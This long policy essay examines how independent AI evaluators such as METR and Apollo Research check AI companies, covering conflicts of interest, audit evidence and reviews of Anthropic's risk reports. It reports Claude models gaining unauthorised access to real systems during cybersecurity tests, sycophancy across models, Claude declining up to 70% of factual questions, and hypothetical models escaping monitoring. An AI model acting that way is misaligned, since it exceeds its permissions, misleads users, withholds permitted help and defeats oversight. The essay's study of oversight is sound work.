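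Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had fired, gave their own account in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak said that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without giving details, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and according to the letter had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

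OpenAI denied this in a statement on 9 October, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not specify what the researchers had done.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it can't describe without revealing the same secrets again. The researchers may also have made reasonable decisions about what to share but broken unclear rules. Only Korbak's account expressly connects a dismissal with METR, so the three cases may not all have concerned the same conversations.

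The researchers fear that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated about them, have discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety. This is plausible, though hard to measure. An engineer who helps an outside investigator has to decide during each conversation what is relevant and what is too sensitive to share. If a wrong decision might get the engineer fired, the safest course is to say as little as possible. Evaluators would then miss the unplanned remarks from which they learn which records to request, and their reports would be less informative even if the company redacted nothing.

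Whistleblowers also take a risk when they report to evaluators. Neither METR nor Apollo Research can order OpenAI to reinstate a dismissed employee, and both owe the company confidentiality. Legal protection for whistleblowers often depends on whom they tell, and may not cover a report to a private evaluator. Apollo Research must also tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee, so anyone who wants to remain anonymous needs another route, such as a regulator.

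Companies have a legitimate interest in controlling what their staff tell METR, since it works with several competitors and a careless remark could reveal one company's plans to another. Clear written rules would protect that interest without leaving employees to guess what they may say. The rules could list the few subjects that staff must not discuss with an approved evaluator, allow everything else, and promise that nobody will lose their job over an honest mistake. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by encouraging its staff to speak openly with METR's team.

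## Conflicts of interest inside and outside the company

Even with clear rules about what they may say, employees and outside evaluators can have reasons to play down a danger. An employee may own shares in the company, and an evaluator may hope to be invited back. Their research can be misleading without anyone lying, because a study involves dozens of small judgements, and if each is slightly biased in the same direction, the result can be badly wrong.

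### How honest in-house research becomes biased

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, so employees who find bad news can lose money by reporting it. If a researcher with $2 million in shares reports a problem that delays a launch and lowers the company's value by 5%, the researcher loses $100,000. Most people would still report a clear danger, but they might examine an unwelcome result more closely than a welcome one.

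Rechecking only unwelcome results can make a safety test much less likely to catch a dangerous model. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. The team accepts every pass but reruns each failure in case of a software bug, and clears the model if it passes the second time. A dangerous model now has to fail twice before anyone acts, and if the two runs are independent, the chance of that is only 64%. A second rerun would lower it to 51%. Looking for bugs is good practice, but looking for them only after failures biases the result, even though nobody has faked anything.

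Researchers who own no shares still depend on the company for promotion, computing power and their next project, and the managers who decide these things may want a model launch to go ahead. A researcher who raises several false alarms may also lose the influence needed to stop a real danger, and so has good reason to save objections for the worst cases. If everyone on a team does this, moderate warnings never reach decision-makers.

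A company can also bias its research through the questions it funds, even if every study is flawless. For example, its researchers may correctly establish that a chatbot won't help with chemical weapons, but never study whether lonely users are becoming dependent on it. At a workshop held by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reports that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

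Researchers employed by AI companies usually need permission to publish. If a company runs ten sound studies and releases only the seven with reassuring results, the published papers are misleading as a group even though each one is accurate. Readers can't correct for the omission because they don't know the other three studies exist.

### What developers have to lose

Defenders of in-house research can accept all this and still argue that developers are well placed to find dangers. Their staff know how they trained the model, can test it months before anyone else, and can change it themselves. They may also recognise an odd log entry that an outsider wouldn't know to request.

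Owning shares can tempt a company's risk staff to withhold bad news, but it also gives them a reason to prevent disasters, which would hurt shareholders. A company could remove the temptation by giving these staff no shares, but it would have to pay them more cash instead. Otherwise, good researchers would have a reason to move to better-paid jobs making models more capable.

Liability and reputation also give a company reasons to do honest research. A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, fines and a loss of customers, while an evaluator that missed the danger would lose mainly its reputation. But a company can't lose more than it has, so if one worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, other people bear at least nine-tenths of the loss. Fear of liability works only when others can trace the harm to the company, and it can also discourage research, because a written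 warning may later prove that managers knew of the danger.

These incentives are therefore strongest for faults that customers would soon notice, and much weaker for systemic risks, whose harms may be rare, hard to trace or too large for any company to pay for. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence" in appropriate cases.

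### Evidence from pollution audits and drug trials

The best evidence on how much an auditor's incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, run with the state regulator. The experiment randomly assigned 233 plants to a different audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

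The experiment randomly assigned auditors to the 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so choosing more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement. Plants audited under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

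AI developers who choose their evaluators have a similar influence over them, even without paying them. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator with a 90% chance of renewal each year can expect nine more years of access on average. If a harsh report lowers the yearly chance to 50%, it can expect only one. If evaluators were assigned at random, what they write would not affect whether they get more work.

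Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. A technician can check a reading by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can do the same for an estimate of how likely a model is to undermine human control. As Cotra points out, researchers have no settled method for measuring that risk, so there would be no way to decide who had earned a bonus for accuracy. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, while most AI evaluators can only publish their findings. And because the experiment changed several things at once, its results don't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself.

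Many auditors in Gujarat were reporting false numbers, so drug research offers a better comparison for bias among honest people. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 non-sponsored studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

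Poor technique did not seem to explain the gap, because sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A sponsor can instead compare its drug with a weak rival or leave disappointing results unpublished. Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs already more likely to work, which would produce a gap without any bias. The review can't fully separate these explanations, because nobody assigned sponsors at random.

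An AI company can likewise run a test perfectly and still have chosen an easy one. But it is less obvious in AI which results are favourable. A high score on a hacking test may attract security firms as customers but alarm regulators, so a developer might be tempted to exaggerate the model's skill to the firms and play it down to the regulators. Drug companies also have to register many trials in advance, which makes missing results easier to spot, whereas AI developers have no comparable public register for their safety tests.

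### Evidence from AI research

Studies of bias in AI research mostly count papers and reports, which gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked at computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This shows that the opportunity for influence is common, but not that the money changed anyone's findings.

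*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what five AI companies and six American universities chose to study, based on 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. The researchers also found large gaps in research on misinformation, addictive features and medical uses.

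One would expect this pattern if companies avoided questions whose answers might reflect badly on a product already on sale, but also if they concentrated on unreleased models because nobody else could study them. A count of papers can't distinguish between these explanations, and it leaves out any work that companies kept private.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their model releases and 183 later evaluations. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers said they often gave low priority to disclosing what only they could report, such as the sources of their training data, unless it helped sell the product or satisfied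 a regulator. This suggests that the gaps in reporting come more from incentives than from a lack of knowledge, at least for social impacts. The study did not compare developers with outsiders on loss of control or biological weapons.

In a few cases, a developer and an outsider have judged the same evidence about those risks. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this. In its review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR was less satisfied than Anthropic in both cases, but two reviews of one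 company by one evaluator can't establish a pattern.

### Checking the case against METR

METR's independence came under attack in September 2026, after Amodei named it as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's social ties, free use of models, indirect funding and small staff, and Anthropic's power to end its access. Most of the essay's factual claims hold up, but some of its conclusions do not.

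METR had already disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also housed some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. The comparison is reasonable for personal relationships but not for money, because American companies pay the accounting firms that audit them, while METR takes no cash from the developers it assesses.

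METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. It calls the amount "significant" but gives no figure, while Gyges values it in the millions of dollars. That estimate is plausible, since thieves ran up roughly $600,000 of usage in March that did not at first stand out from METR's own. With about $71 million in recent funding commitments, METR could probably pay for its queries for some time if a company withdrew free use, but it can't buy access to unreleased models.

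Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. These links are public, and Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving.

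Gyges also says that METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research organisation, and that Coefficient Giving had funded the programme. Gyges suggests that the funder probably expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this can't be proved. METR's published donor list names neither organisation, but the list is incomplete, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

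The same list does show that money from Anthropic investors can reach METR by other routes. It includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. These links don't show that either man has any say over METR's findings. METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies and gifts made at their direction, but its published summary of the rule does not mention investors.

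Gyges's figure of about 35 employees also looks roughly right. METR lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. Gyges's guess that only a tiny fraction work directly on evaluations is harder to support, since METR had six people working at Anthropic by October. Still, six people are too few to monitor a company with thousands of employees.

Anthropic agreed to share a wide range of transcripts and let employees discuss confidential information for METR's investigation of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension. Anthropic would damage its reputation if it ended a well-publicised arrangement after a critical report, but METR couldn't force the company to continue.

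Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervision a malicious lie, because none of these facts shows what Amodei intended. The essay also claims that societies normally let industries regulate themselves only in fields such as entertainment, but a private body, FINRA, supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency's oversight.

METR's main safeguard is its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. The test is sensible, but METR's own staff apply it. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether outsiders agree with the staff's judgments.

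Terms can also vary between METR reports. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it wrote the first draft of a summary for Anthropic's safety document, and Anthropic could then review and edit the draft (METR, 2026). METR approved the final wording and disclosed the process, but that summary deserves less weight than a report over which METR had full editorial control.

### Effective altruism and evaluators for hire

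Other critics suspect METR of the opposite bias. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems. Someone who has long expected a catastrophe might overstate a danger that someone close to Anthropic might understate.

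METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit either accusation neatly, since it criticised the reasoning in the company's February report and accepted the main conclusion about risk in the August one. That doesn't prove METR is neutral, and its beliefs may influence what it studies more than what it finds. In its stated mission, METR gives particular attention to humanity losing control of AI, so it is unlikely to tell the public much about discrimination or addictive chatbots.

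A company could balance this by hosting organisations with different concerns, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. But a second organisation adds less if it shares people and donors with the first. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, as Bak-Coleman notes. If METR and Transluce agree about OpenAI, their agreement may be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected organisations.

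Family ties can also connect people inside and outside a company. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. A rule that covered pending appointments would also require the dates of any earlier discussions about the appointment. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees are well suited to judge the models.

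Commercial evaluators depend less on donors. Booz Allen tests AI systems for paying clients, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment, as they do in larger, established industries. Fees could support many more evaluators than charity does, but they also give evaluators a reason to please whoever renews their contracts.

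Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture. One evaluation fee can't matter much to a firm that size, though it may matter a great deal to the manager responsible for the account. The larger conflict is probably Accenture's partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would exclude an embedded evaluator with "other significant commercial business" of this kind.

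### Remedies and their weak points

The AI Office has proposed scoring outside evaluators partly on their independence from developers. It presented the system to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission. Evaluators would need to understand the hazard, be skilled in testing, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its current views in October and may still change them.

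In a combined score, high marks for expertise could offset low marks for independence and hide a serious weakness. Separate minimum scores would prevent that. The AI Office's summary also focuses on the developer's influence, so an evaluator partly owned by a competitor might still score well. Because the AI Office chose the workshop's participants largely for their experience in evaluation, some may have been commenting on rules that will later apply to them.

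Public declarations of interest require fewer resources, but their value depends on which interests they cover. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, published in December 2025, includes a checklist for independent evaluations that covers whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this omits recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

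Bak-Coleman gives several examples. One member of METR's team was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the study of its research speed, yet the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No". The answer was literally correct, and Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures. Another researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on its report about four developers, including OpenAI, but the checklist omitted the earlier job. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, which would cover many such moves.

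AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose any shares that a competitor of the company they are evaluating holds in them, but it does not expressly forbid that competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but if it still owns shares, AEF-1 would require only disclosure. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, may join the discussion but may not vote on the related recommendations.

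Even full disclosure of a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when it was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. People who were told about the conflict did not discount the advice enough. The stakes were small and the advisers weren't professionals, but the result is a good reason not to assume that declaring a conflict solves the problem.

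Pooled funding would remove the direct payment from a company to its evaluator. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund. This resembles the central fund in Gujarat, except that the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start it. If companies decided who received grants, an evaluator might worry about offending all of them at once. A fund would be safer if members had to pay for several years in advance and had no vote on individual grants. Even then, a company could redact an evaluator's evidence unless the contract limited its right to do so.

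A public body or other third party could also assign evaluators to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment. This would protect evaluators who publish unfavourable findings, provided the company had no veto. But few organisations have the necessary skills, and random assignment might send biologists to study computer security. The third party could instead choose at random among the two or three organisations qualified for each task. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Competitors would have the skill and no reason to flatter each other, but they might exaggerate faults or copy what they saw.

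Rotation and cooling-off periods, which nuclear and bank regulators already use, would make assessors less tempted to write reports with a future job in mind, but they would also reduce the number of experts available, who are already scarce. Suppose 100 people are qualified to assess AI companies and 20 of them move between assessing companies and working for them each year. A two-year ban would keep up to 40 of them out of some assessments at any time. A narrower rule would bar people only from assessing their former employer, and require anyone who begins job talks with a company to stop assessing it immediately.

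## Duplicated work and what a second look adds

Few people are qualified to assess AI companies, so it matters whether they spend their time repeating work the developer has already done. Critics of outside study reasonably object that outsiders may use most of a short engagement to confirm results the company already has. Outsiders also start with less knowledge than the developer's staff, who can rerun an experiment overnight.

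The company's experts lose time too. Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions about one document for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Suppose four evaluators each send a company 25 questions, 15 of which are on every list. Staff then write 100 answers when 55 would be enough. At two hours per answer, the 45 repeats take 90 hours, more than two weeks of one researcher's time.

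### Repetition, replication, review and new study

How much of this is waste depends on what the outsiders do.

| Activity | What outsiders do | What they may discover |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Run the developer's own test again on the same model | Coding mistakes, or results the developer reported selectively |
| Replication | Design their own test of the same question | A result that depends on one way of testing |
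| Review | Check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion | Gaps in the argument, or wording that is too confident |
| New study | Investigate something the developer left alone | A danger nobody was looking for |

The complaint that outside researchers duplicate a developer's work applies best to repetition, in which they rerun the developer's own test. A repeated result adds little to what the developer knows, but it is useful to readers who don't trust the developer. Replication takes more work because the outsiders have to build their own test, but they may find that the original was too easy. A review needs little computing power but depends heavily on what the developer discloses.

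A new study doesn't duplicate earlier work, but it may find nothing, and the company can refuse to cooperate. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic was originally meant to include a check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### An example with 100 flaws

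Suppose a model has 100 flaws. In-house testing finds 70 of them, and an outside team working alone would find 60. Their combined total depends on how many flaws both miss.

If the misses are independent, the outsiders have a 60% chance of finding any given flaw, whether or not the company knows about it. They find 18 of the 30 flaws the company missed, which brings the total to 88. Even in this fairly good case, the other 42 flaws on their list (70%) are repeats. If the outsiders find only flaws the company already knew about, the total stays at 70.

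| Outside team | Flaws it finds | New to the company | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same blind spots as the company | 60 | 0 | 70 |
| Misses flaws independently of the company | 60 | 18 | 88 |
| Uses a method suited to what the company misses | 30 | 20 | 90 |

The team in the bottom row is the most useful, even though it finds half as many flaws as the others. A company that ranked evaluators by how many flaws they found would probably not invite that team back.

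Hiring more testers helps less than changing the method. If the teams miss flaws independently, a second outside team as good as the first would raise the total from 88 to about 95, and a third would raise it to about 98. If all the teams share the company's blind spots, the total would stay at 70 even with ten teams. Real teams probably fall in between, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find, and evaluators and developers often use the same public benchmarks and may share assumptions. Gyges cites the social ties between METR and AI companies as a conflict of interest, but people who know each other well may overlook the same things even without a conflict.

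Close agreement between two teams may mean that they have found nearly every flaw or that both have missed the same ones, so it can give a false sense of safety. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. The same method estimates the total number of flaws by multiplying the lengths of the two teams' lists and dividing by the number of flaws on both. If a system has 100 flaws, and the company finds 70 while outsiders working independently find 60, about 42 will be on both lists. The estimate is then 70 × 60 ÷ 42, or 100, which is correct. But if all 60 of the outsiders' flaws were already on the company's list, the formula would give 70, and people would wrongly conclude that no flaws remained to be found.

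The example also treats all flaws as equal. One way for a model to escape its monitoring could matter more than 50 rude answers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports after the company's own staff had reviewed them, which makes the reports a good test of these ideas. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's released models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with both an internal review by two employees and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so readers could compare the internal and external reviewers' objections.

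In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and development and that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. The model already scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same reassuring result as 16 who thought it was zero.

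Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the participants whose answers implied less risk, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their answers, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

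METR also found a gap in the argument. AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even if people still chose the direction of the work.

METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based that agreement on its own tests of the model and on the months people had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Although the seven-week review confirmed the original answer, Anthropic could not safely have used the same survey to clear a stronger model, and someone who read only the company's report might not have realised that. METR recommended adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and measuring how fast research was moving.

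Rerunning the company's capability tests would have revealed none of this. METR found the missing answer through review, by asking for the questionnaire and for details of the follow-up.

However, METR did not review the same report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters had been off for these chats over 11 months, and that it downgraded its February verdict. A second reader of the February argument would probably have missed this too, unless they had checked whether the filters were running.

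#### The figure of 1.97

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that matters for its early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

The result of 1.97 is 1.5% below two, so the public statement was literally correct for that indicator. But nobody can measure research speed to within 1.5%. If the measurement had a standard error of 0.2, an invented but modest figure, there would be roughly a 44% chance that the true value was above two. Anthropic privately thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance, but it still considered a figure above two plausible.

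The 1.97 therefore supports the verdict in METR's November review that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, even though the catastrophic risk from them was low. It doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed it. METR read the company's own figures and disagreed about how to describe them, without discovering a new fact about the models. A member of the public could not have done the same.

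#### Agreement for different reasons

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

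Both organisations rated the risk as low, but a reader who saw only the ratings would miss their disagreement about why, which matters for later models. If a model is safe because its aims are good, a more capable model trained in the same way may be safe too, but if it is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, its safety is no reassurance about a more skilled model.

Anthropic's report also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model. A review like this takes little effort and may well catch contradictions or weak reasoning. But Claude's agreement is poor evidence on the main question, whether Anthropic's models can be trusted, because Anthropic trained Claude.

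In these reviews of the February and August reports, METR changed the reasons for a conclusion or how much confidence it deserved, but never reversed Anthropic's judgement that the current risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may share some of its assumptions. The reviews alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

#### A discovery before the outsiders arrived

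Preparing for outside investigators can itself expose a mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. AI agents helped search for the relevant transcripts but missed some.

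In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that it had previously overlooked some transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

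METR didn't find the fourth incident, but its request led Anthropic to recheck its own records. Outsiders would struggle to do the much larger search that followed, because few evaluators could get access to 481 million transcripts, let alone pay to process them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment and safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests, and both published their findings in August.

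OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. Its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but was concerned about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse. It also found some sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model from both companies except o3.

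This was replication with different methods, and it took fairly little extra work because both companies had already built the tests. It also gave each company some idea of whether its own tests were missing something. A company that only tests its own models can't easily tell whether a high score means the model is good or the test is easy.

The comparison has limits. Each company had developed its tests largely while working on its own models, so the tests may have suited the other's models less well. Neither was given the other's unreleased models, training data or incident records. The two companies also compete for the same researchers and use similar training methods, so they probably share some blind spots.

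### Which risks each side covers

People need to know who has studied what to divide the work sensibly. No published study seems to map this for systemic risks. The closest is by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, who compared developers' reports with outside evaluations, but it covers social impacts such as bias. The Belfer Center has catalogued outsiders' findings, but not developers' own.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most policies concentrated on known risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most companies scored close to zero on promises to search for risks nobody had yet identified, and their plans for preventing loss of control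 were very undeveloped.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than its policy requires. Their results still suggest that an outside team would add more by searching for unfamiliar dangers than by giving a model another standard biology test.

Even a long report can leave out a major risk. Mowshowitz notes that the core threat models in Anthropic's August report are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not cyberattacks. METR's reviews of that report cover the sections on misalignment and automated research. METR has also said that it lacks the expertise to judge how close AI is to automating biological or cybersecurity research. Even an evaluator that does excellent work can leave the same gap as the developer if it covers only the developer's chosen topics and stays within its own expertise.

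### Ways to reduce the waste

A shared set of tests would save every evaluator from building its own and make results easier to compare, but everyone would miss the same things. Suppose a standard test has a 30% chance of missing a danger that is present in five companies' models. If all five use that test in the same way, there may be a 30% chance that nobody notices the danger. If they use five independent tests, each with a 30% chance of missing it, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. Companies can also train their models to do well on a widely known test.

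A fault in a shared test set-up can expose every developer that uses it to the same risk. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety claims, since nobody has settled how to measure loss-of-control risk. A compulsory test for that risk would therefore be premature. Shared reporting rules seem much safer. Evaluators could all state which model version they tested, how many attempts they made and which safeguards were on, while still choosing their own methods.

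Companies could also answer common questions once and give the same file to several evaluators. In the example with four evaluators, this would save 45 answers. METR did something similar on a small scale when it reviewed the February report, reusing answers and internal documents from an earlier review. However, a common file spreads the company's secrets to more organisations, and every evaluator misses whatever the file leaves out. If Anthropic had given its original 141,000 transcripts to five evaluators, all five would have missed the fourth incident. Each evaluator therefore needs some right to ask for material outside the file.

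Published test results would reach even researchers who have no agreement with a company. These researchers could skip a test that others had already run well, or see that a supposedly settled question rested on 16 survey responses. For this to work, the results would have to include failures and explain the methods used. Preparing them takes staff time, and detailed results could help attackers or competitors. Published results may also steer later researchers towards the developer's way of thinking. Outsiders can guard against this by listing the dangers they consider likely before they read the company's list.

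Teams save the most effort when they agree to divide the topics, but fewer people then check each subject. In the example with 100 flaws, two independent outside teams that each examined everything would raise the total found to about 95. If each examined only half the subjects, the total would be 88, for half the work. Specialising might make up most of the difference. If it helped each team find 80% of the remaining flaws in its subjects instead of 60%, the total would be 94.

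That calculation assumes that every flaw falls within some team's topic. If a model combined manipulation with hacking to escape its controls, two teams might both miss it because each expected the other to look. Developers shouldn't divide up the topics alone, since they might leave out those on which they expect to do badly.

### A sensible division of labour

In-house teams should do most of the routine and very large jobs, such as testing every version of a model during training or searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. They have the access and the computing power, and an outside team would nearly always be slower.

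Outsiders can then check a random sample of this work. If a company has run 200 tests and 20 are faulty, a team that reruns 20 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one faulty test, provided it recognises the fault. This takes a tenth of the effort of rerunning all 200. The company also has a reason to be careful with every test, as long as it doesn't know in advance which ones the outsiders will choose.

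The most consequential claims, such as those about whether a model can escape monitoring, justify paying for a full replication, preferably by people who use a different method. Review is worth doing for every major risk report, because in seven weeks a small METR team found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's February argument. Evaluators should also keep some of their time for questions on nobody's list. Some of that time will produce no findings, so a company or funder that counts only findings will be tempted to cut it first.

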